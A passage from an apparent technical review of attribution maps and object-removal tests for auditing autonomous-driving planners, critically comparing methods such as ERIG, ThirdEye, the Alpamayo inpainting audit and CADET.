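Here gᵢ is the gradient for input i, and τ is the temperature. Suppose three inputs have gradients of 3, 1 and 0 at some step and all change by the same amount. IG attributes 75, 25 and 0 per cent of the change in output to them. ERIG attributes about 89, 6 and 4 per cent with τ = 3, and about 40, 31 and 30 per cent with τ = 30. A higher temperature makes the map steadier because the weights depend less on the gradients, but the map also contains less information about them.

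In the example, ERIG assigns 4 or even 30 per cent of the change to the third input, which has no effect on the output at this step. This is worrying for anyone looking for misleading cues. Unlike IG, ERIG doesn't always give zero to an input that the network never uses. ERIG's weights are also all positive, so it can't show that one input raised the output while another lowered it.

The table gives results for two of the six networks in the main tests. Insertion and deletion measure faithfulness by restoring or removing the highest-ranked pixels. The two instability measures give the largest change in the map after 50 small random changes to the picture. The relative measure accounts for the size of the map's original values.

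| Network and measure | IG | SmoothGrad | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101: insertion (higher is better) | 0.395 | 0.183 | 0.489 |
| ResNet101: deletion (lower is better) | 0.388 | 0.514 | 0.327 |
| ResNet101: absolute instability | 0.687 | 0.139 | 0.000086 |
| ResNet101: relative instability | 30.3 | 102.3 | 1.07 |
| ViT-Base: insertion (higher is better) | 0.535 | 0.367 | 0.693 |
| ViT-Base: deletion (lower is better) | 0.649 | 0.798 | 0.490 |
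| ViT-Base: absolute instability | 0.468 | 0.045 | 0.0003 |
| ViT-Base: relative instability | 20.6 | 12.5 | 4.95 |

Across the six networks, ERIG was 1,600 to 16,000 times as stable as IG by the absolute measure, but only 4 to 84 times as stable by the relative measure. The relative figures are the fairer comparison because spreading a total over many pixels makes each value small, and small values can only change by small amounts.

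On average, ERIG was about 55 times as stable as the next-best method, but it led by only 0.44 per cent in faithfulness. As the temperature rose, the paper's measure of noise kept improving even after the maps had begun to lose useful detail. A completely uniform map would have no noise, but it would be useless.

The other remedies did less well here. SmoothGrad did worse than IG on insertion and deletion for all six networks. Guided IG did worse than IG on deletion for all six and was less stable by the relative measure for four. Kapishnikov and colleagues, however, had reported that Guided IG beat related methods in nearly every experiment.

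### Equally faithful maps that disagree

An auditor can't always settle such conflicts by choosing the method with the best faithfulness score. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) reports a case where the scores didn't help. It studies neural networks that plan delivery routes by choosing the next customer one step at a time, but don't steer vehicles. Afifi explained these choices with plain gradients, IG and DeepLIFT.

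When Afifi altered the data of the customer that the gradient method ranked highest, the solver changed its choice in about half of all steps. On average, this rate differed by no more than 0.02 across the three methods, yet they assigned attribution to different kinds of information. For one type of solver, gradients put about 60 per cent of the attribution on vehicle capacity and customer demand, whereas integrated gradients put the largest share, more than 40 per cent, on delivery times. DeepLIFT tended to put more weight on the solver's record of its own progress.

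Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can support different accounts of a decision. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because the methods disagreed about which facts about each customer mattered, but the test altered whole customers and so did not check that disagreement. Similarly, removing a cyclist from a scene can show that the cyclist affects the plan, but not whether the cyclist's speed or position is responsible.

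Afifi also ran a version of the randomisation test. Altering the top-ranked customer changed the choice in 47 per cent of steps for one trained solver and in 27 per cent for a copy with random weights. For another solver, the figures were 49 and 12 per cent. Afifi takes the smaller difference as a sign that part of the first solver's attribution comes from the network's design rather than its training. It could also mean that the first solver's random copy changes its choice easily after any alteration.

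### Tests that rank the same methods differently

Faithfulness scores depend on how the tester removes pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) ranked eight methods twice on the same small photographs, first removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. When they filled the gaps with a fixed colour, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, so a method's rank in one did not predict its rank in the other.

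The shape of the gaps was the main cause. If a method highlights a dog and the tester blanks out those pixels, a dog-shaped hole remains. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the outlines of such holes, and it identified the object almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full photographs.

They then filled each gap with a blend of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the gap much harder to recognise. The correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.61. Although the maps were unchanged, the version of IG averaged over noisy copies moved from last place to first among the four versions when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

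The same thing happens on a smaller scale with driving images. In *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict which of four actions were possible in a street scene: moving forward, slowing down, turning left and turning right. They compared six methods on 1,000 images by hiding the top-ranked parts of each image, up to 20 per cent of it, in three ways. The scores sum the network's remaining accuracy, so lower is better.

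| Method | Pixels replaced by average colour | Image patches set to zero | Attention to patches cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNNA (Zhu and colleagues' own) | 644.5 | 643.0 | 649.7 |
| AttIG (attention, gradients and IG) | 651.7 | 653.1 | 656.4 |
| GenericAtt (attention and gradients) | 654.5 | 652.6 | 653.2 |
| AttIN (attention and signal size) | 661.2 | 658.4 | 652.8 |

SNNA, which includes averaging over noisy copies, came first every time. AttGrad always came fifth and raw attention weights always came last, though neither is in the table. The order of the other three methods reversed when Zhu and colleagues cut off attention instead of replacing pixels. The gaps between these three are small, so they may be best described as tied. A developer who reported only one column could still present any of several methods as the runner-up.

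Zhu and colleagues call their maps noise-free but acknowledge that nobody has labelled which highlighted pixels are noise. They leave the faithfulness of the remaining highlights to future research.

### Two successive frames of one drive

When a map changes between two frames, the planner may have reacted to something new, or the gradients may have fluctuated while the plan stayed much the same. An auditor can't tell which happened from the two maps. It can help to make many copies of the first frame, add noise typical of the vehicle's camera to each, and compute a map for each copy. A difference between the original two maps needs explaining only if it is clearly larger than the differences among the maps of these copies. For an object-level planner, the copies could include reordered object lists, since reordering alone shifts PlanT 2.0's plans.

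The auditor also has to define what counts as the same decision, because a planned path nearly always moves by a few centimetres from one frame to the next, unlike a classifier's label, which either changes or doesn't. The auditor should therefore report the change in the path, in metres, with every pair of maps.

Averaging the maps over half a second of driving would steady them, but it would also blur the moment when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

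None of these experiments measured how much a planner's attribution maps vary between successive frames. Ghorbani and colleagues used separate photographs, as did the ERIG tests, and Zhu and colleagues scored single street images. XPeng's maps come from a real planner, but they show only one moment in each of seven selected scenes. Mapping every frame of a ten-second video at 20 frames a second would take 40,000 gradient calculations, assuming one scalar target and 200 steps per map. Replacing each frame with 20 noisy copies would raise that to 800,000.

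## Attribution statistics as a warning of planner errors

An attribution map that is too unstable to read in detail might still help detect planner errors. Without interpreting the map, an engineer could reduce it to a few numbers, such as how concentrated the highlights are, and check whether those numbers are unusual when the planner makes a mistake.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested whether attribution statistics can warn of errors in three end-to-end planners. They reason that a plan based on one small patch of the scene is fragile, because covering or altering that patch can change the plan.

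### How the method ranks image regions

The planners receive images from six cameras. The method divides these into small patches and scores a set of patches S by

F(S) = −a × ‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖ + b × ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖.

Here ŷ is the original planned path, ŷ(S) is the path when the planner receives only the patches in S, and ŷ(V∖S) is the path when it receives all the other patches. The weights a and b are fixed in advance. A set scores well if keeping only its patches preserves the plan and removing them changes it.

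The search starts with no patches and keeps adding the one that raises F the most. Each patch's attribution is the increase in F when it is added. To save time, the method ranks groups of neighbouring patches first and then the patches within each group.

This works well for the toy planner that brakes for a stopped car or a red light. With both weights at 1, F is −1 for the empty set, 0 for either object alone and 1 for both, so each object gets an attribution of 1. Removing one object at a time gave each an attribution of zero.

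### Three numbers for one map

Yang and colleagues normalize each map to sum to 1 across the pixels of all six cameras, then compute three statistics.

Entropy measures how evenly the attribution is spread over the whole set of images:

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is a pixel's share. With only four pixels, equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give 0.17.

The second statistic is the spread within a camera, which is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre in the image. Two equal highlights 100 pixels apart are each 50 pixels from their centre, so their spread is 2,500. Cameras with more attribution count for more when the spread is averaged across cameras.

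The third is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all six cameras have equal shares and 0.83 if one camera has everything. If the front camera has half and the others have a tenth each, it is 0.33.

If the argument about fragile plans is right, bad plans should have attributions with low entropy, low spread and a high Gini coefficient. Readers can't check this directly from the published tables, because the sign of each statistic is flipped where necessary so that a higher value always means a worse plan. The paper's broader impacts statement lists "spatially diffuse" attribution as a warning pattern, which contradicts the argument's prediction of low spread.

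### Results on three planners

Yang and colleagues computed the statistics for every sample in the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They used two measures of a bad plan: ADE, the mean distance from the path the human drove, and predicted collision, where the planned path overlaps the recorded position of an obstacle.

Bad plans might simply be more common in crowded scenes, so the paper also tries to predict errors from the scene alone. Its three main controls describe how many objects are visible and how they are distributed within and between the cameras. An appendix adds ten more, including the vehicle's speed, the number of objects within 5 metres and the number of approaching vehicles.

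The table gives the AUROC for predicted collisions, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Signal | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.721 | 0.691 | 0.606 |
| Spread within a camera | 0.615 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Imbalance between cameras | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.602 |
| All three statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Three main scene controls | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Ten further controls | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
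| All three statistics and the ten controls | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.772 |

The combined statistics remained predictive on new scenes. When Yang and colleagues fitted the weights on 80 per cent of the scenes and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.78 for all three planners. Entropy was the most useful statistic for BridgeAD and UniAD, but it was almost unrelated to ADE for GenAD, where spread was best. An auditor would therefore have to fit the alarm separately for each planner, using recordings in which the errors are already known.

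The rank correlation with ADE was weaker, at about 0.3 for each planner. The statistics therefore account for only about 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the variation in how the plans rank by error.

### What an alarm would do with 1,000 frames

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 new frames and wants to find the 100 plans with the highest ADE. The results on held-out scenes imply roughly the following.

| Frames flagged | Worst plans caught | False alarms | Worst plans missed | Caught by random choice |
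|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17–22 | 28–33 | 78–83 | 5 |
| 100 | 40–42 | 58–60 | 58–60 | 10 |
| 200 | 61–64 | 136–139 | 36–39 | 20 |

Flagging 100 frames finds four times as many bad plans as picking 100 at random, which would save a reviewer a good deal of time, but it misses more than half of the bad plans. The margins of error are wide. For UniAD, the number of bad plans caught among 100 flagged frames could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 55.

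Rare events are harder to predict reliably. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 plans lead to a predicted collision. If the scores of good and bad plans follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm with an AUROC of 0.77, set to go off for a tenth of the good plans, will catch about 4 of the 10 collisions and raise 99 false alarms. An engineer looking for scenes to study could accept these error rates, but a driver could not.

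### Simpler signals do nearly as well in places

The ten additional controls weaken the case for attribution more than the three main ones do. For BridgeAD and UniAD, they reach an AUROC of about 0.7, which reduces the attribution statistics' lead to less than 0.1. Counting the objects to the left and right of the vehicle gives 0.669 for UniAD, close to the 0.691 for entropy.

The control model's score of 0.477 for GenAD looks wrong. It is worse than guessing, yet vehicle speed, one of the ten controls, reaches 0.648 by itself. A model that combines ten signals should not normally do worse than the best of them, so this one was probably a poor fit, and the comparison makes attribution look better than it should.

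For UniAD, speed alone is a better warning of high ADE than all three attribution statistics together, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.30. A faster vehicle covers more ground in the same time, so the same mistake produces a larger distance error. Yang and colleagues connect this with Li and colleagues' criticism of nuScenes in *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024). Using speed also avoids computing an attribution map, which takes 21 minutes.

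However, speed is almost unrelated to UniAD's predicted collisions (0.509). Adding the attribution statistics to the ten scene controls also raised the AUROC for all three planners, and raised UniAD's correlation with ADE from 0.41 to 0.48. The maps seem to contain some information about errors that the controls lack.

### Errors, danger and computing time

A high ADE may only mean that the planner chose a safe path different from the human's. The collision measure is closer to what an auditor cares about, but it is also measured in open-loop tests.

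Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They warn against treating an AUROC of 0.77 as certification that a planner is safe, and they recommend closed-loop testing alongside any practical use of the statistics.

The method is also far too slow to use in a moving car. One map takes about 174 seconds for GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270 for UniAD. Computing maps for 1,000 UniAD frames one after another would take about 15 days.

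Gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients (IG) would be much faster, and Yang and colleagues suggest trying them in future work. But IG with a black baseline would tend to produce concentrated maps at night, so the alarm might respond to darkness instead of a bad plan. Yang and colleagues tested only one other method as an alarm, RISE, which masks random parts of the images. RISE was less faithful than their own method and gave a weaker alarm, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. They also measured the faithfulness and speed of EAGLE, which was more faithful but took four to five times as long.

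### ThirdEye

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) used attribution maps to predict failures while a simulated car was driving. The paper calls them attention maps, but they are SmoothGrad maps, which are computed from gradients rather than from a transformer's attention weights.

Stocco and colleagues trained DAVE-2, an early NVIDIA steering network closely related to PilotNet, to drive on a track in the Udacity simulator in sunny weather. They then tested it in darkness, rain, snow and fog, and tested 20 deliberately faulty versions in sunshine. The cars left the road 349 times in total, and the faulty versions accounted for two thirds of these failures.

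ThirdEye reduces each attribution map to one score. Stocco and colleagues tried three scores: the map's average brightness, the change in the map since the previous frame, and the error when a second network, trained on maps from normal driving, compresses and reconstructs the map. They set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of short stretches of normal driving would trigger an alarm.

The score based on change predicted 99 per cent of the failures on average, and 98 per cent when the alarm had to come three seconds ahead. Its precision was 44 per cent, so more than half of the alarms were false. The proportion of false alarms would be much higher on a real road, because failures are rarer there. With one-second stretches, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 180 false alarms an hour.

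In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) retested ThirdEye on 265 failures from the same three sets of simulations. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original. This time they calculated the actual frame rate of each recording instead of assuming 15 frames per second. They also tested an ensemble of several copies of the steering network, trained from different random starting points, which raises an alarm when the copies disagree about the steering angle.

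| Alarm | 2022: recall / precision (%) | 2024: recall / precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye (change between frames) | 99 / 44 | 88 / 24 |
| SelfOracle (unfamiliar camera images) | 86 / 31 | 79 / 60 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | – | 94 / 78 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | – | 94 / 96 |

Recall is the share of failures that an alarm predicted. ThirdEye performed clearly better than SelfOracle in 2022 but worse overall in 2024, so these rankings depend a lot on the details of the test. ThirdEye was still better at catching the faulty networks. The ensembles performed better than both, and ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than the ensembles.

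### An alarm need not explain anything

The ensemble's disagreement was the best alarm of the four, even though it doesn't show which part of the image caused the trouble. ThirdEye's scores also discard most of the information that would make a map an explanation. Average brightness is the same whether the highlight is on the lane line or on a tree. The change between frames, as the paper prints the formula, averages increases and decreases together, so a highlight that moves from the lane line to the tree without changing strength scores zero.

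Entropy also does not depend on which object is highlighted. Highlights of equal size and strength on a pedestrian and on a billboard give the same value. A frame with low entropy may be worth examining, but an auditor still has to find out what the planner relied on, for instance by removing objects from the scene one at a time.

A statistic that gives useful warning of planner errors therefore does not prove that the attribution maps behind it are faithful. A map could be wrong about every object and still change consistently when the planner is likely to make an error, much as engine noise can warn of a fault without identifying the part.

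Conversely, a faithful map may give no warning. For the planner that brakes only when the dashboard light is on, a faithful map would highlight the light whenever it affects the braking, including on every normal drive. An alarm like ThirdEye's, which learns what is normal from the planner's own maps, would classify this dependence as normal, so the fault that attribution is supposed to reveal would never set it off.

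Attribution alarms have one practical advantage over ensembles. ThirdEye and the method of Yang and colleagues both work on a single trained network, while an ensemble requires the training data and several new training runs, which an outside auditor is unlikely to get.

### Attention, danger and the training reward

How engineers train a planner may also affect whether danger produces a detectable change inside it. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini et al., 2026) compared three reinforcement-learning agents with the same design and training data but different rewards. The basic reward penalised only collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The minimal reward added an incentive to follow the route. The complete reward also covered comfort and the speed limit, and penalised the agent whenever it came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

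These agents receive lists of road users, road points and route points instead of camera images. Benabdelouahad and colleagues recorded the agents' attention weights in 50 scenarios from Waymo's data. Attention weights show where information flows, but not what determines the output. The researchers measured danger by the time to collision, with a risk of 0 at three seconds or more and 1 at impact.

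In the 31 scenarios where the risk varied enough to measure, the complete agent's attention to other road users tended to rise with the risk, with an average correlation of +0.29 within a scenario. Pooling every moment from all 50 scenarios gave only +0.09, which Benabdelouahad and colleagues regard as a misleading underestimate. The pooled figure does understate how attention shifts during one drive, but it is more relevant to an alarm with a single threshold, which has to work across all drives.

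Attention patterns differed considerably between the agents trained with different rewards. The minimal agent gave 33.5 per cent of its attention to the route, and the complete agent gave 16.4 per cent. In one scenario, attention to other road users rose with the risk for the complete agent (+0.61) and fell for the minimal agent (−0.39), so an alarm tuned on one agent could fail on the other. Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute the reversals to the reward alone, but they compared one trained copy of each agent, and retraining the same design can change how a model uses its neighbours.

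Entropy rose slightly with danger, from 1.77 to 1.80 bits on average, although the argument about fragile plans would suggest a fall. It rose because attention shifted from the road, which usually dominates, to the other road users. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, who measured the entropy of attribution over pixels and compared it with errors in the plan. Danger and error are different, since a planner can handle a dangerous scene well or an easy one badly. But the result means that nobody can assume in advance whether entropy should rise or fall.

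Benabdelouahad and colleagues decline to treat attention as an explanation of the agents' decisions, but they describe the complete agent as having a "vigilance prior" because, in 16 of 26 scenarios, it gave other road users more attention during calm stretches than the minimal agent did. Yet 8 of the 50 scenarios ended early because the complete agent collided or left the road, while none ended that way with the minimal agent.

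## Removing objects from the scene to audit a planner

Bilodeau and colleagues recommended running a model on changed inputs instead of relying on its attributions. For a driving planner, this could mean deleting a parked van from the scene and measuring how many metres the planned path moves. In mid-2026, two groups tested end-to-end planners by removing objects, and for both the hard part was interpreting the changes in the path.

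### Early deletion tests

Removing objects from the scene began as a way to save computing time. In *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation*, Refaat, Ding and colleagues (2019) wanted to reserve the limited processing power of Waymo's vehicles for the road users most likely to change the plan. For planners that don't log their reasons, they suggested comparing the plan for an empty road with the plan for a road with only one other road user.

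Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, used deletion to test models that forecast the path of a Waymo vehicle. Five people reviewed each 20-second recording and marked every road user that might influence the driver. The researchers kept the road users that at least one reviewer had marked, about 13 per cent, and deleted the rest. If the labels are right, the forecasts should hardly change.

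For one model, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the error in a single scene changed by an average of 0.141 metres, or 38 per cent of the original error, rising in some scenes and falling in others. Across all the models, this average change ranged from 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. In a few scenes the error changed by several metres.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. The models may have overfitted to irrelevant details, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or may use other vehicles to work out where the road is. Nearly empty scenes may also be rare in the training data, in which case the emptiness itself caused part of the change. The results give this last explanation some support. Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.131 metres on average across the models, while deleting only as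 many as there were relevant road users changed it by 0.051 metres.

### Painting objects out of a picture

Removing an object is easy if the planner's input is a list of objects. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses an object-level design partly so that researchers can add, remove or move objects. Removing an object from a camera image leaves a hole that has to be filled. If researchers cover a van with a black rectangle, the planner might treat the rectangle as an obstacle, so its path could change because of the rectangle and not because the van is gone. Inpainting reduces this problem by using an image generator to fill the hole with plausible road, pavement or buildings.

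In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used inpainting to audit Alpamayo 1, an open driving model from NVIDIA. From each of 210 nuScenes scenes, they chose the front-camera image with the most objects. These images contained between 6 and 32 objects each. One program found the objects and another traced their outlines. Google's Gemini then removed a single object from each copy of an image, producing 3,062 edited images.

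Alpamayo 1 can produce a different path each time it runs, so Panda and colleagues averaged several sampled paths for each image. They then computed the average deviation,

AD = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖,

where p̄ₜ is the averaged position at time t and T is the number of time steps. This is the ADE between the model's two averaged paths, so it doesn't need a human driver's path.

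Panda and colleagues ranked the objects in each scene by AD. The table shows the main classes.

| Class | Number of objects | Mean AD (m) | Scenes where it ranked first | Share of the class that ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 9 | 19.1 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 30 | 16.4 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 41 | 7.7 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 48 | 7.9 |
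| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 78 | 5.0 |

Some of these results make sense. Buses and trucks ranked first far more often than expected from how many there were. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, though the colour was clear for only 119 of the 531 lights. But fire hydrants had a higher mean AD than trucks or people, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another case, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one who was stepping into the vehicle's path.

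The class pattern is also weaker than it looks. With 210 first places for 3,062 objects, about 7 per cent of objects would come first if all were equally likely to. People and traffic lights come first only slightly more often than that. Buses and trucks clearly exceed that rate, but they are also large, so painting one out replaces much more of the image than painting out a pedestrian.

### How much of the ranking is noise?

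Some object must rank first in every scene, even if none of them matters. Panda and colleagues therefore ran the audit three times with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. The next table compares their results with those expected from random rankings, assuming 15 objects per scene and counting an object as stable only if all three runs agree.

| Measure | Observed | Random rankings |
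|---|---|---|
| Objects that kept their exact rank | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Top-three objects that stayed in the top three | 39.7% | 4% |
| Average gap between an object's highest and lowest rank | 4.7 places | 7.5 places |

The rankings contain information about the objects, but an auditor who ran the test once and reported the top three would probably name different objects after running it again. Panda and colleagues infer that the model rarely relies on a single object. They may be right, but random variation in the model's output would also make the rankings unstable.

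Alpamayo has a lot of such variation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the model first writes a sentence linking its driving decision to causes in the scene. A second network then starts from random noise and refines it step by step into accelerations and curvatures, which determine the path. Suppose the sampled positions at some moment scatter along the road with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a tester averages six of them. Two such averages from the same image would typically differ by about 0.46 metres, which is as large as the change from removing a person in the audit.

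The noise can't be that large in every scene, because a quarter of the removed cars moved the path by less than 0.054 metres. One could easily measure it by running the unedited image twice with different seeds and computing the AD between the two results, but Panda and colleagues report no such figure. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did measure the equivalent for PlanT 2.0, and set their relevance thresholds at the 99th percentile of the shifts that reordering the object list produced.

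Other results from the Alpamayo audit are equally hard to interpret without an estimate of the noise. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3 per cent of cases. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but chance alone would give nearly the same percentage. They also measured the signal that the model's language network passes to the network that draws the path. For about 17 per cent of the removals, this signal hardly changed, yet the error of the best path changed by more than the median amount. Panda and colleagues suggest that the influence bypassed the signal they measured. This is possible because the path network also receives other internal values from the language network, but random sampling would produce the same pattern.

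The test conditions may also have affected the rankings. Panda and colleagues blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model one still image, although it normally receives several cameras and a short history. It is hard to tell from a still image whether a pedestrian is starting or finishing a crossing, which might explain why the wrong pedestrian ranked higher. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, that blanking the camera input moved the paths of two Alpamayo versions by more than 3 metres on average. The audit's rankings may therefore not hold when people use Alpamayo as NVIDIA intended.

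### Better controls for edited images

Manalu and colleagues removed objects under more natural conditions. They painted each object out of every camera view and frame in which it appeared, and used the same random seed for the runs before and after the edit. They also had five people rate three removal tools for realism and completeness. The best tool scored 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, mainly because it also erased shadows, reflections and glare. They discarded any edit that left traces of the object, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights.

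Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, measured how much the editing itself affected the plans. They removed pedestrians from real street images and ran six planners, including Alpamayo 1.5, on the results. A separate detection program found the pedestrian in every original image and still found one in 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. When the researchers painted patches onto empty road, the plans moved 5 to 17 per cent as far as they did when a pedestrian was removed. Inpainting artefacts therefore explain some but not most of the change in the plans.

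The study also shows that a measure like AD leaves out whether an object's presence increases or reduces the clearance. At the recorded speeds, the pedestrian clearly affected the plan in 121 cases. The pedestrian's presence increased the clearance in 43 of them and reduced it in 42. AD would count all of these as influence, although a planner that moves towards a pedestrian has a serious fault.

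Yang, Huang and colleagues then picked out 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian went. Putting the pedestrian back produced avoidance, defined as at least half a metre more clearance, in only 15 of them. This is alarming, but the recording vehicle was standing still in most of these scenes, so the researchers set the planners' speed input to 4 or 8 metres per second, which contradicted the images. Using only the recorded speeds gave a similar rate, with one avoidance in 53 cases.

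Darkening whole images to imitate night moved every planner's path further than removing the pedestrian did. This comparison gives a useful scale for AD, but it isn't quite fair to the planners, because darkening changes every pixel and removing a pedestrian changes only a few.

### CADET's test for physical plausibility

A large AD shows that an object influences the planner, but not whether it should. Guo and colleagues designed CADET to address that second question. They tested it on SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that detects road users in six camera images and passes up to 50 of them to its planning stage, each as a separate set of numbers. CADET sets one road user's numbers to zero and reruns the planning stage. This avoids editing the images, but the zeros may be an unfamiliar input to the planning stage.

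For each detected road user, CADET computes

score = influence × (1 − plausibility).

The influence is the change in the plan when CADET removes that road user, divided by the largest such change in the scene. The plausibility estimates whether the road user could physically affect the vehicle:

plausibility = c × max(π, τ) × ω.

Here c is the detector's confidence, π is the overlap between the road user's expected movement and the vehicle's lane, τ rises as a collision gets closer in time, and ω is a class weight, higher for pedestrians than for cars. CADET flags a score above 0.5 as a spurious dependency. The full method also raises the score if the influence varies across weather and road conditions, but an audit of single frames can't measure this variation.

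Suppose a parked van well away from the lane has an influence of 0.7 and a plausibility of 0.1. Its score is 0.7 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.63, so CADET flags it. A car directly ahead has an influence of 1 and a plausibility of 0.8, but its score is zero because CADET zeroes the score of anything with a plausibility of 0.6 or more. CADET also doesn't flag a distant tree with an influence of 0.05, because the planner hardly uses it.

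Nobody knows which dependencies in a real planner are spurious, so Guo and colleagues built an artificial benchmark of 400 scenes. Its simple planner brakes for real hazards, but it also has planted faults that make it brake for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards in sunshine. The next table compares CADET with three simpler rules. F1 combines precision (here, the share of flags that are correct) with recall.

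| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Large influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies with the weather | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

CADET finds roughly 236 of about 265 planted faults and raises 12 false alarms. Flagging every influential object finds 244 but raises more than 470 false alarms, most of them for vehicles and pedestrians that the planner is right to brake for.

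This shows that both parts of the score are needed, but the benchmark favors the method. The same researchers wrote the plausibility rule and planted the faults, and nearly all the faults involve stationary objects beside the road, which the rule scores close to zero. When the planted faults had only a weak effect on the simple planner, CADET's F1 fell to 0.61.

### What CADET found in real frames

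Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive on 81 frames from nuScenes. Removing a physically plausible road user changed the plan by an average of 4.6% of its size, while removing an implausible one changed it by 0.5%. They interpret this ratio of about 9.5 to 1 as a sign that the planner mostly relies on the right things.

But the ratio compares individual road users, and the implausible ones are far more numerous, so their small influences can add up. In a related analysis of the same frames, Guo and colleagues counted 64 relevant road users and 3,151 irrelevant ones in the background. When they removed all the implausible road users from a frame together, the plan changed by about 0.11 on a similar scale, more than twice the average effect of removing one relevant road user. Part of that change may come from the emptiness of the scene, as in the earlier forecasting tests. Guo and colleagues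 acknowledge that CADET can miss a dependency spread thinly over many objects.

They also report that the most influential implausible road user in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant one. So in some frames, the planner depended heavily on a road user that the rule classifies as irrelevant. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the largest of about 40 values against an average. If 40 influences with a mean of 0.005 followed an exponential distribution, a common pattern with many small values and a few large ones, the largest would be about 0.02. The reported 0.048 is more than twice that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

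Finally, Guo and colleagues deleted the flagged road users and had SparseDrive plan without them. Its average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0 to 0.08 per cent. They conclude that open-loop scores do not reflect a change in what a planner relies on, which agrees with the earlier finding that these scores hardly change when the camera input is removed. But the result would look the same if the flagged road users had little effect on the driving, and Guo and colleagues describe the reliance as "real but bounded".

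### Faults that the plausibility rule cannot catch

CADET's verdicts depend on a handwritten rule that sometimes conflicts with good driving. Suppose a child is standing still on the pavement, 4 metres from the centre of the lane. The child is outside the lane and not moving towards it, so the plausibility is zero. If a planner sensibly slows for the child, and little else in the scene affects the plan, CADET will flag this as a spurious dependency. Deleting the flagged objects would then produce a plan that doesn't account for the child.

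CADET can also make the opposite error and miss a real fault, because it never flags a plausible object. A planner might follow the car ahead through a red light instead of responding to the light. The car is a plausible object, so the audit would approve the planner's dependence on it. An auditor can catch this fault only by testing how the planner responds, for example by deleting the car and checking whether the vehicle then stops at the light.

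Dividing by the largest influence in the scene also gives one object an influence of 1 even on a quiet road where no object moves the plan by more than a centimetre. If that object is a parked car far from the lane, CADET flags it. An auditor should therefore record the change in metres beside every score.

CADET is also limited to removing what SparseDrive has detected as a road user. Guo and colleagues introduce causal confusion with the example of a planner that learns to slow down near a particular building. Their audit could not find that fault, because the building is never in the list of detected road users. Nor could it find a planner's reliance on shadows, glare, the dashboard light of the earlier example or the vehicle's own speed. Inpainting can remove some of these from the image, but only if the tester thinks to remove them. Panda and colleagues, for instance, removed only objects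 that their detection program recognised.

### When two objects each block the way

Removing one object at a time can miss objects that affect the plan, however carefully the tester edits the scene. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, give the example of a vehicle waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two cars approach. If the tester removes either car, the vehicle still waits for the other. Neither removal changes the plan, so both cars appear irrelevant, although they are the only reason the vehicle is waiting.

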